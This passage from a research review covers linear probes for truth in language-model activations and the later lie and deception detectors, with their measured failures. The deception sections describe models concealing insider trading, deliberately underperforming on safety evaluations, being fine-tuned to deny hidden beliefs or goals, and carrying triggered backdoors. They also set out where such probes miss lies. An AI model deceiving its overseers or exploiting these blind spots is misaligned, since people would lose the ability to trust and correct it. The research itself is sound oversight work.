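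The two directions explain the failure on negation, but a probe can avoid that failure without identifying them. Ordinary logistic regression, fitted to affirmative and negated statements together, was 94.6% accurate on unseen topics. A classifier that Bürger and colleagues built from t_G, with a threshold that depends on whether the sentence is negated, reached 93.9%. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, Mistral and Llama 2 models, but didn't test whether changing activations along these directions affects a model's answers.

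### Nine tasks at every layer

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Their nine tasks range from single facts to equations with three operations. The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers. The last column gives the share of the activations' variance along the probe's direction at layer 25.

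| Task | Example | Where probes start to work | Variance along probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France | Early to middle | 17.0% |
| Negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle | 13.6% |
| Two facts | It is the case both that … and … | Early to middle | 29.3% |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille | Early to middle | 3.3% |
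| Counting, five cities | Exactly 2 … are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund | Late | 1.1% |
| Counting for two countries, six cities | Exactly 2 … are in Germany and 1 in Greece: … | Late | 1.1% |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late | 1.0% |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late | 0.7% |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late | 0.5% |

#### Early layers get negation backwards

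Probes fitted to single facts were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But from layer 4 to layer 10, the same probes had an AUROC near 0 on negated facts, meaning they ranked almost every false statement above almost every true one. In the middle layers, they ranked negated facts correctly.

The relative strength of the two directions accounts for this. At layer 7, t_P explained about 38% of the truth-related variance and t_G about 10%. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied in a closely related model, each explained about 33%. By layer 16, t_G was stronger than t_P, which was weakening.

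If the two directions are perpendicular, these shares imply that the angle between d₊ and d₋ is 126 degrees at layer 7 and 90 degrees at layer 12. A difference-in-means probe fitted to affirmative statements should therefore swap true and false for negated statements at layer 7, do no better than chance on them at layer 12, and classify them correctly in later layers.

Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional picture holds only for a transitional stage in the model's processing. For simple facts, this strengthens the case for a general truth direction, because t_G is the one that persists in the later layers.

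They also describe the early probes as capturing sentence polarity, which isn't quite right. All affirmative sentences have the same polarity, so a polarity feature alone couldn't separate the true ones from the false ones, though a feature for whether the city and country belong together could.

#### Counting and arithmetic

A model can check the two-city count by comparing two facts, and probes for that task behaved much like probes for two facts. Adding a third city lowered the best AUROC from about 1.0 to about 0.8. Adding a fourth and fifth made little difference, so the difficulty seems to come from having to count at all.

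Probes also generalized poorly to harder tasks. A probe fitted to two-city counts had an AUROC of 0.57 on five-city counts, although one fitted to five-city counts reached 0.82. A probe fitted to equations with two operations stayed below 0.65 on equations with three.

It's unclear how much of this reflects truth directions themselves, because Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could judge the harder statements correctly. Their false equations are off by at most 10, so a rough estimate isn't enough to reject them. If a small model never computes whether an equation is true, no direction in its activations can separate the true equations from the false ones.

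The result for five-city counts is harder to dismiss because the activations contained information that the two-city probe missed. However, the more difficult statements were also longer, and the researchers acknowledge that this may have affected the results.

A small share of variance doesn't explain the failures either. At layer 25, true and false equations with one operation separate clearly along a direction that accounts for 1.0% of the variance, while true and false five-city counts overlap heavily along one that accounts for 1.1%.

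### Asking the model for a verdict

The experiments so far in this section gave the model a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues also put the statement in a prompt that starts with "Is the following correct?" and ends with "Answer:", and probed the last token. For single facts, negated facts and pairs of facts, the resulting truth directions were almost perpendicular to those from bare statements, but directions from differently worded instructions were closely aligned with one another.

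Replacing the final colon with a full stop changed little. Leaving out "Answer:" brought the directions back close to those for bare statements, even though the prompt still contained the question. Random words followed by the statement and "Answer:" also shifted the directions, but less than a real question did.

This is probably because the model has to produce its verdict right after "Answer:". Marks and Tegmark had found that activations at the end of such a prompt already encode the answer. The probe may then be reading a later stage of the computation, in which case the instruction didn't necessarily change how the model represents the statement's truth.

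Instructions also helped some probes to generalize. A probe fitted to one-operation equations had an average AUROC at layer 25 of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks with bare statements, and 1.00 with instructions. A probe fitted to two-operation equations generalized only weakly to the same tasks with bare statements, but reached 0.96 with instructions. Equations share almost no surface features with sentences about cities, so this is good evidence for a truth direction shared by both. In the Gemma models, by contrast, the probes that improved most clearly were those fitted to the three counting tasks.

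#### Why the angle between probes can mislead

Two probes can be nearly perpendicular and still give similar answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* compares the ordinary cosine between two probes, v and w, with a weighted version:

cos_Σ(v, w) = vᵀΣw / √(vᵀΣv × wᵀΣw),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. This is simply the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Suppose the activations have a variance of 1 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, with no correlation between the two. The probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) then have an ordinary cosine of −0.8, but their scores correlate at 0.83.

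The weighted cosine predicted how well a probe fitted to one dataset would do on another, with an R² of 0.98 across pairs of datasets, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. This isn't very surprising, since a probe whose scores agree with those of a good probe will also rank the examples well. The weighted cosine also can't be used to predict how well a probe will do on an unlabelled domain, because calculating it requires a probe fitted to that domain.

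The right angles that Poulis and colleagues measured are therefore weak evidence by themselves. In their direct test, which is stronger evidence, probes fitted to bare statements did worse on prompts with instructions. Performance dropped sharply at certain layers for single and negated facts, and the gap was large for the counting tasks.

### More varied training data

A probe may fail on new data because the model has no shared truth direction, or because the probe learned some other direction from narrow training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, tried to distinguish these possibilities with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model.

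A logistic-regression probe fitted to TruthfulQA was 82.3% accurate on new examples from that dataset but only 54.4% accurate on eight other datasets. Retraining the whole model on TruthfulQA to judge answers gave 79.5% and 56.5%. This more flexible method also did poorly on the other datasets, which suggests that the training data was the problem. Asking the model whether each answer was correct gave 63% accuracy on both TruthfulQA and the other datasets.

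Liu and colleagues then assembled 49 datasets covering 17 tasks. They held out three whole tasks for testing: completing sentences, answering short factual questions and summarising texts. They fitted a preliminary probe to each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, selected the best one or two heads for each training dataset, and fitted the final probe to all the selected heads together.

The final probe was about 70% accurate on tasks it wasn't trained on, 14 percentage points better than a probe trained on one dataset. It did well with an average of only ten examples per dataset, so the variety of the data mattered much more than the amount.

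This is evidence of something shared between tasks, but 70% is far below the scores on simple statements. For many of the datasets, GPT-4 wrote the false answers, while the correct ones came from the original data, so a probe could gain some accuracy on new tasks by detecting which answers GPT-4 had written.

#### Does the model or the probe fail on negation?

Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, suspected that probes fail on negation because some models lack a consistent truth direction. For each of eight Llama models, they fitted probes to affirmative statements and tested them on the negations, counting a topic as a success if the AUROC exceeded 0.5. The table leaves out the instruction-tuned versions of the three smaller models, whose probes succeeded on the same number of topics as those for the original versions.

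| Model | Topics with successful transfer |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 6 of 6 |

Bao and colleagues conclude that more capable models represent truth more consistently. But they probed only one layer of each model, layer 12 in Llama-3.1-8B. Poulis and colleagues found t_G and t_P equally strong at that layer, so a later layer might have given better results.

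Poulis and colleagues also found good transfer among simple factual tasks, including negated ones, in models with only 2 and 3 billion parameters. These models are newer than Llama 2, so capability may still matter, but the choice of layer probably explains part of the trend.

Bao and colleagues also checked that the probes weren't creating the separation themselves. On statements about animals, every probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the trained Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 on a copy with random weights.

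Their other tests support a general truth direction. Probes fitted to affirmative and negated statements also worked on conjunctions, disjunctions and multiple-choice questions from MMLU. On MMLU they generally did better than probes fitted to MMLU questions, so clean training examples can matter more than a close match to the test. Putting five solved questions before each new one improved the scores, which changed little when three of the five solutions were wrong. The probe's output therefore depended mainly on the final answer, and errors earlier in the prompt had little effect.

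### Premises and corrupted statements

A truth probe's output should change when context changes whether a statement is true. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether probes respond to relevant context but not to irrelevant context.

The researchers used pairs of sentences in which a premise supports or contradicts a hypothesis. In one example, the premise "Four children are playing in some water" describes a picture, and the hypothesis is "The children are wet". A second dataset has school science questions. They scored each hypothesis by itself and after the premise, a statement that the premise is incorrect, an unrelated premise, or random characters. They tested four Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

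Schouten and colleagues express a probe's errors as multiples of the effect of a supporting premise. If a probe gives a hypothesis a probability of 0.5 by itself and 0.8 after a supporting premise, the effect is 0.3. If an unrelated premise raises the probability from 0.5 to 0.65, the error is 0.15/0.3, or 0.5.

Now suppose the text labels the premise incorrect and the probe gives a probability of 0.6. If the model should accept that label, the probability should be at most 0.5, so the error is 0.1/0.3, or 0.33. If the model should use its own estimate of whether the premise is true, the probability should stay at 0.8, so the error is 0.2/0.3, or 0.67. No probe can have zero error by both standards, so the two errors help to show which policy a model follows.

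The probes' outputs generally changed in response to relevant premises, but often changed in response to irrelevant text too. The kind of error depended on the layer, the model and the data. When Schouten and colleagues moved the activation of a premise along the probe's direction, the position of the hypothesis along that direction also changed. So the direction seems to play a part in the inference from one sentence to the next, rather than merely reflecting its result.

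A good truth probe should respond to a relevant premise, since nobody can tell whether the children are wet without knowing about the picture. Responses to irrelevant text are the evidence that a probe is fragile. Because of them, a threshold chosen for isolated statements may not work for the same statements in a longer text.

In *LLM Knowledge Is Brittle*, Haller and colleagues (2025) corrupted the statements themselves. According to Poulis and colleagues' summary, truth probes again proved more fragile than earlier researchers had assumed. Haller and colleagues' subtitle attributes this to a reliance on "superficial resemblance".

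*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, by Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, raises a different objection, to the use of only two labels. According to Poulis and colleagues, it proposes a classifier with more than two classes that uses the activations of many tokens instead of one. A true-or-false probe has to label every statement true or false, even if the model has learned nothing about the subject, and such statements may account for some apparent failures of a truth direction.

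### Can general and specific directions coexist?

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers a way to reconcile these results. It proposes that some directions in a model's activations track truth in every domain, some in a few domains, and some in only one. A probe fitted to one domain may find a mixture of these directions, so it could fail in other domains even if a general direction exists.

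The main experiments used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of statement: facts, definitions, logic, fiction and ethics. One of the fictional truths is "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor". Probes fitted to any one kind worked well on the other four.

These probes did little better than chance on two further datasets, with AUROCs of about 0.55. One contains answers that the model changed to agree with a user. In the other, ordinary true and false statements follow a request to pretend to be dishonest. But a single probe fitted to all the domains together did well on every one.

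#### What the joint probe shows

The joint probe's success is the main evidence for a general direction, but a model without one could produce the same result. Suppose a model stores the truth of facts as (±1, 0) and the truth of fiction as (0, ±1). A probe fitted to one domain alone can't classify the other, but the probe (1, 1) classifies both perfectly, even though the model stores their truth along orthogonal directions.

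Proponents of the hypothesis themselves suggest that their general directions may be such combinations. A better test is to leave a domain out of the joint training, as Liu and colleagues did with whole tasks. Their 70% result is evidence that some of the structure is shared.

Another problem is that the researchers count true statements in the pretending dataset as lies, because the user expects false ones. A probe that detected truth would therefore have an AUROC of 0, and reversing its sign would make it perfect. The probes fitted to the five kinds of statement scored about 0.55, so the request to pretend must have disrupted their ability to detect even plain truth.

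A probe that succeeds on both this dataset and ordinary facts has to reverse its classification depending on the prompt. The joint probe's direction is therefore closer to a direction for honesty in context. It can't be a truth direction in Marks and Tegmark's sense, because that concerns only whether a factual statement is correct.

#### Erasing one kind of truth

The evidence for narrower directions is better. After using INLP to remove directions that worked across many domains, the researchers still found directions that predicted truth well in one domain and were close to chance in the others. Some of these directions may be quirks of a dataset, like the topic-specific features that Bürger and colleagues found for cities.

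Another experiment used LEACE to erase one kind of truth, then fitted new probes to the other kinds. Each new probe was still perfect on its own kind but now failed on some, though not all, of the others. If all kinds relied on one shared direction, erasing it would have hurt performance on all of them.

The researchers also fitted these results with a simple model of which domains share directions. The model gave the most weight to directions shared by three to six domains, rather than to one shared by all of them. The experiments are therefore better evidence for several partly shared directions than for one fully general direction.

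Interventions were inconclusive because their effects were small. On factual questions, adding directions for single domains to Llama-3.1-8B's activations raised the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the incorrect answer's by about 5% on average. Adding the general direction lowered it by about 7%.

The hypothesis is also hard to refute, since almost any mixture of successful and failed transfers would be consistent with it. It would be more informative if it predicted which domains share directions before anyone fitted the probes.

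### Why a truth direction would form

Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that truth directions arise because true statements tend to appear together in ordinary text, as do false ones. For example, a text that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say later that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can better predict the second.

They looked for this pattern in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled each event as certainly true, certainly false or something less certain. Of the events labelled certainly true or certainly false, 2.1% were false. Two events in the same article were both false 0.09% of the time, about twice the 0.044% expected by chance.

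This is only loosely related to the hypothesis, because the labelling scheme counts an event as false if the text says it didn't happen. A meeting would be labelled false even if the text accurately reported that it didn't take place. The figures show that denials cluster, but they don't establish that mistakes or lies do.

#### How much a model gains

Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which the pattern holds exactly. Each text has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute, as in "France Paris Italy Rome". Both attributes are correct with probability ρ, and otherwise both are random.

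Suppose the model has memorised the correct attributes and there are A possible attributes, where A is large. Its average loss on the final token is

- H₂(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log A if it ignores whether the first pair was correct, and
- (1 − ρ) log A if it takes this into account,

where H₂(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). Keeping track of truth therefore saves H₂(ρ). The saving is one bit when half the texts are true and 0.08 bits when 99% are, the proportion in most of the experiments.

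#### How one layer can do it

In the simplest version of the model, a single attention layer transforms each token's vector and averages the results. After training, a subject token adds a vector for its correct attribute and subtracts its own vector. An attribute token likewise adds the vector of the subject it belongs to and subtracts its own.

| Pair | First token contributes | Second token contributes | Sum |
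|---|---|---|---|
| France Paris | Paris − France | France − Paris | 0 |
| France Rome | Paris − France | Italy − Rome | Paris − France + Italy − Rome |

The contributions cancel in a true pair if they are equally strong. In a false pair, four perpendicular vectors remain, and their sum has length 2 if each has length 1.

At this point, a linear probe still can't tell true pairs from false ones. The remainder points in a different direction for each false pair and averages to zero over all pairs, so true and false pairs have the same mean activation. By the theorem behind LEACE, no linear probe can then beat a constant guess on cross-entropy.

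Normalization then rescales every activation to the same length, here 1. Suppose the remainder is perpendicular to the other part of the activation, which has length 1. After a true pair the remainder is zero, so the other part keeps its full length. After a false pair the remainder has length 2, so the total length is √(1² + 2²) = √5, and rescaling shrinks the other part to 1/√5, or about 0.45.

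Part of the rest depends only on the token's position, so before rescaling it is the same in every text. After rescaling, its size depends on whether the pair was true, which a linear probe can detect. Rescaling also makes the model's prediction for the second subject more confident after a true pair and less confident after a false one, which lowers the loss.

#### Memorising first, separating later

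Ravfogel and colleagues also trained a version that learned all its vectors, with 512 subjects, 512 attributes and ρ = 0.99. It memorised the correct attributes within the first 1,000 training batches. At that stage, it predicted the correct attribute even after a false pair.

Around batch 7,500, after about a million examples, a linear probe could suddenly separate true pairs from false ones. At about the same time, the model became less confident in the correct attribute after a false pair. As in the simple version, the separation appeared only after normalization. Raising the share of true texts to 99.9% delayed the separation, and with no false texts it never appeared in this version.

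The same two phases occurred in small transformers with up to nine layers that were trained on pairs of English sentences, either both true or both false. In the pretrained Llama 3 8B, putting false sentences instead of true ones before a factual sentence lowered the probability of the correct ending by a factor of about 4.5. Adding the difference between the mean activations for true and false sentences to the model's activations tended to raise that probability again.

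These results fit the hypothesis, but they don't show that Llama 3 computes truth by the same cancellation, and Ravfogel and colleagues don't claim that it does. They trained the small transformers on one relation at a time, such as where a person works. So the experiments explain how a truth direction could form for one kind of fact, but not why different kinds would share it.

"Truth" in the artificial language also means the attribute that most often follows a subject. If most texts repeated a misconception, such a model would memorise it and treat the correction as false.

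## 2024 to 2026: probing a model's own answers for errors and lies

Most of the truth probes described so far classified statements written by researchers. When a model writes the text, a user may want to know whether its answer is correct and whether the model is lying. Researchers usually say that a model lies if it states something it believes to be false. A question about the capital of Australia shows the difference between an error and a lie.

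| The model believes the capital is | It answers | Correct? | A lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | Yes | No |
| Canberra | Sydney | No | Yes |
| Sydney | Sydney | No | No |
| Sydney | Canberra | Yes | Yes |

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie in a way that includes even the last answer, although it happens to be true.

A truth probe can at best reflect what the model has learned, so it should rate the honest mistake in the third row as true. A lie detector should not flag the mistake either, but a probe for correctness might flag it if the activations show that the model was unsure.

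### Errors show up at the answer itself

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, fitted linear probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct. Four Mistral and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters wrote free-form answers to questions from ten datasets.

Earlier probes had mostly read the last token of an answer. Orgad and colleagues also probed the "exact answer", the part that determines whether the answer is right or wrong. In a long reply about the capital of Connecticut, this is the word "Hartford". The table gives AUROCs for the instruction-tuned models on trivia, sentences with an ambiguous pronoun (Winobias) and mathematics.

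| Method | Mistral: trivia / pronouns / maths | Llama: trivia / pronouns / maths |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own scores for the exact answer's tokens (lowest one) | 0.75 / 0.53 / 0.71 | 0.79 / 0.61 / 0.89 |
| Probe, end of the question | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.72 | 0.77 / 0.80 / 0.72 |
| Probe, last token of the reply | 0.71 / 0.82 / 0.74 | 0.81 / 0.86 / 0.82 |
| Probe, exact answer | 0.85 / 0.92 / 0.92 | 0.83 / 0.93 / 0.95 |

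The probes at the end of the question do well before the model has written an answer, so they must be detecting something other than whether the answer is true, such as how hard the question is for the model.

Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question and fitted probes to recognise the pattern of errors. The AUROC was 0.84 to 0.90 for questions that drew more than ten different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for those where the model kept giving the same wrong answer. Probes seem to detect uncertainty better than confident mistakes.

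The probe detects more than a question's difficulty. When Orgad and colleagues used it to choose among the 30 answers to each question, accuracy rose on all three tasks. Difficulty can't explain this gain, because it is the same for all 30 answers. In some groups of trivia questions that the model usually got wrong or answered inconsistently, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points, although these groups also had the most room to improve.

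The probes transferred poorly. Orgad and colleagues fitted a probe to each dataset and tested it on the other nine, using a lenient score that counts a perfectly reversed ranking as a success. Most probes beat chance but rarely beat the model's own token scores. The exceptions were tasks that need similar skills, such as two sets of factual questions. The researchers conclude that models have several skill-specific representations of truth, and that earlier evidence for a universal one may be overstated.

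Token probabilities can't explain all of that earlier evidence, though, as Marks and Tegmark's results on negated statements showed.

### Are correctness directions really at right angles?

In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for a geometric reason why probes fail to transfer. They gave five small models multiple-choice questions, each with one possible answer filled in. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the correct one, then averaged these differences over 50 questions.

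The comparison with wrong answers is essential. On school science questions from the ARC-Challenge benchmark, Gemma-2-2B's direction from wrong answers to the correct one picked the correct answer 66.5% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the model's own probabilities. A direction from no answer to the correct answer picked it only 27.6% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because it mostly captured the change that any answer makes to the activation.

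Armstrong and colleagues then compared the directions for ARC, school biology and TruthfulQA. Most cosine similarities were below 0.17 in absolute value, and the largest was 0.31. They conclude that models represent different kinds of correctness in nearly independent parts of the activation space.

Their transfer results don't fully support this. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points. The direction fitted to biology gave no improvement, so it was probably a poor estimate, and a noisy estimate tends to be nearly perpendicular to any other direction. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that a cosine weighted by the data's covariance predicts transfer better than an ordinary cosine.

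The evidence of separation is better for less similar tasks. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most natural way to continue a passage, the ARC direction lowered accuracy by 11 to 27 points. On TruthfulQA, the ARC direction raised accuracy by 5 to 13 points in three small models, while directions fitted to TruthfulQA raised it by 38 to 45.

Judging one answer at a time is harder than choosing among four. The ARC direction reached an AUROC of 0.693 on single answers, compared with 0.578 for the model's probabilities. Armstrong and colleagues also had a model write five answers to each trivia question and used the direction to choose one. The chosen answer was right 35.3% of the time, compared with 36.0% for the model's default answer and 46.7% for a perfect choice. They attribute this to the change of format, because they probed the last token of replies that were often long. That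 fits Orgad and colleagues' finding about exact answers, but the type of question had also changed.

### A probe trained on instructions to deceive

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) built the lie probe that later studies test most often. They wanted to detect strategic deception, in which a model misleads someone in pursuit of a goal. Cooney, Africa and Irving replicated the probe at the UK AI Security Institute in *Did you lie?* (2026), and von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues rebuilt it in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026).

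The training data contain factual statements collected by Azaria and Mitchell, each paired once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest, so only the instruction differs between the two classes. The probe is a logistic regression on activations from before the end of each statement, though the two replications differ on which tokens they use. At those tokens the sentence is usually not yet true or false, so the probe has to rely on some effect of the instruction. A new reply's score is the probe's average output over the reply's tokens.

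Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested this on very different material. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes one scenario in which a model conceals insider trading and another in which it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Other scenarios involve characters with a reason to deceive. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) puts the AUROCs at 0.96 to 0.999.

A working detector also needs a threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose one meant to flag 1% of ordinary replies, and reported that it caught at least 96% of the deceptive ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the published code. The code set the threshold from individual token scores pooled across replies, whereas the probe scores a reply by averaging over its tokens. Correcting the threshold reduced detection on the role-playing dataset from 96% to 73.2%, but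 didn't affect the AUROC.

#### What a 1% false-alarm rate means

Even a better detector than this would raise mostly false alarms if lies are rare. Suppose a probe catches 95% of lies and flags 1% of honest answers, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Out of 100,000 answers:

- 100 are lies, and the probe flags 95 of them.
- 99,900 are honest, and the probe flags 999 of them.

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, about 9%, are real. A reviewer could still use the probe to decide what to check, since reading only the flagged answers would find 95% of the lies in about 1% of the answers. But an alarm would be weak evidence that a particular answer is a lie. If one answer in ten were a lie, as might happen in an investigation of a suspect model, 91% of the alarms would be real.

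### Lying or following instructions?

Because the training labels come from instructions, the probe may detect the instruction instead of the lie. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes of this type flag a model told to deceive even if its answer is correct.

Von Klinski and colleagues tested for such confusions with 15 personas who reject established facts, such as a Ptolemaic astronomer who denies that the Earth travels around the Sun. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. On Llama 3.3 70B, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe separated the persona's answers from the assistant's with an AUROC of 0.862. But the two kinds of answer came after different prompts. When von Klinski and colleagues placed both after the persona's prompt, the AUROC fell to 0.438.

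In another test, giving the correct answer conflicted with following instructions. The model had to add 7 and 6 and put the result in square brackets. The choice was between "(13)", which is correct but breaks the formatting rule, and "[11]", which is wrong but follows it. The same probe's AUROC was 0.170, so it usually rated the wrong answer as more honest. Nearly all the other published probes tested also scored below chance.

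Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own linear probe on simple facts and their negations, together with questions the model was told to answer incorrectly. The probe scored 0.976 on the personas and 1.000 on the obedience test. They had designed the training data to remove these confusions, so the obedience result was expected. The persona result is better evidence, because the training data contained no personas. The training labels mark whether statements of well-known facts are true, so this is a truth probe applied to a model's output, and it can detect a lie only if the model represents that lie in the same way as an ordinary falsehood.

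### Models trained to keep a secret

A more realistic test would use a model that learned to lie during training and has no instruction to lie in its prompt. Liars' Bench, published by Kretschmar and colleagues in 2025, includes both prompted and trained lies. According to Cooney and colleagues, the detectors tested on it, including the instruction-based probe, performed near chance in many settings.

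Cooney and colleagues suspected that some of the trained models in such tests weren't lying. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. They trained 13 models, based on two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen, to have hidden beliefs that appear in their written reasoning. One kind of model believes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. When asked to translate "I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine "allée". The better version showed the belief on 78% of new questions of this sort.

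They compared the instruction-based probe with two other detectors. One was their own follow-up probe, which reads the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?" The other used only the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in reply to 50 unrelated questions. For the activation probes they chose between linear fits and a small non-linear network, so these scores don't test linear probes alone. Balanced accuracy averages the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, and 0.5 is chance.

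| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-based probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Follow-up probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

If the instruction-based probe's false-alarm rate stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught only about 5% of the lies. Its AUROC of 0.75 means it still tended to score lies higher than honest answers, so part of the failure came from a threshold that did not carry over.

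When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret as an instruction, the instruction-based probe was still at chance, but the follow-up probe scored 0.85. The fine-tuning therefore explains the follow-up probe's failure, while the instruction-based probe failed largely because of the kind of lie. A separate language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained liars, but it had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had selected examples whose reasoning reveals the belief.

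Hollinsworth and colleagues at the research organisation FAR.AI later reported much better results on denials of hidden goals. They trained probes on 163,016 conversations, most of which contain statements that earlier text confirms or contradicts. In one test, two models gave the same denial of the same goal, but only one was lying. It was impossible to tell which from the text alone, but the best probe distinguished them with an AUROC of 0.995.

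That probe is a small transformer that reads many tokens in six layers, so its success isn't evidence for a single direction. The training data were also far more varied, so either the data or the probe could have caused the improvement.

### Tests by a developer

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has also published tests of honesty probes. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) made a probe from a single pair of activations, for "yes" and "no" in answer to "Are you a helpful AI?", and used it to catch models trained to misbehave when a trigger appears. A version of this probe scored 0.549 on von Klinski and colleagues' personas. According to Cooney and colleagues, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that probes like Goldowsky-Dill's did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. These studies tested whether the probes work and did not report on their use in released products.

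### Who decides what counts as a lie?

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that the main obstacle to evaluating these detectors is a shortage of examples that anyone can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, in which a model aims to create a false belief. A stick insect deceives predators without any such aim, and a model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may likewise be acting on a learned reflex.

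Role-play is also ambiguous, since a model that plays a liar may only be following the script. And a prompt can change what a model believes, so a statement that contradicts the model's earlier answer may be sincere.

Hollinsworth and colleagues avoid the question of intent by labeling only statements that the model believes to be false, but that belief still has to be established. In one Liars' Bench setting, described in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), a model counts as lying if it changes its answer under pressure not to help with something harmful. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the supposedly correct answers behind these labels for Llama 3.3 70B. The checker disagreed with 34% of the answers used to label lies and 13% of those used to label honest replies. The checker makes mistakes too, but a detector tested on such labels could score badly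 because the labels are wrong.

Asking a model whether it has a hidden objective isn't conclusive either. Llama 3.3 70B answered "yes" when Cooney and colleagues asked it, even though it had no special training.

Cooney and colleagues also point out a circularity. To show that a model is lying, a researcher must first find out what it believes, which is itself a form of lie detection. Test sets can therefore include only lies that researchers can already identify, and detectors may do worse on others.
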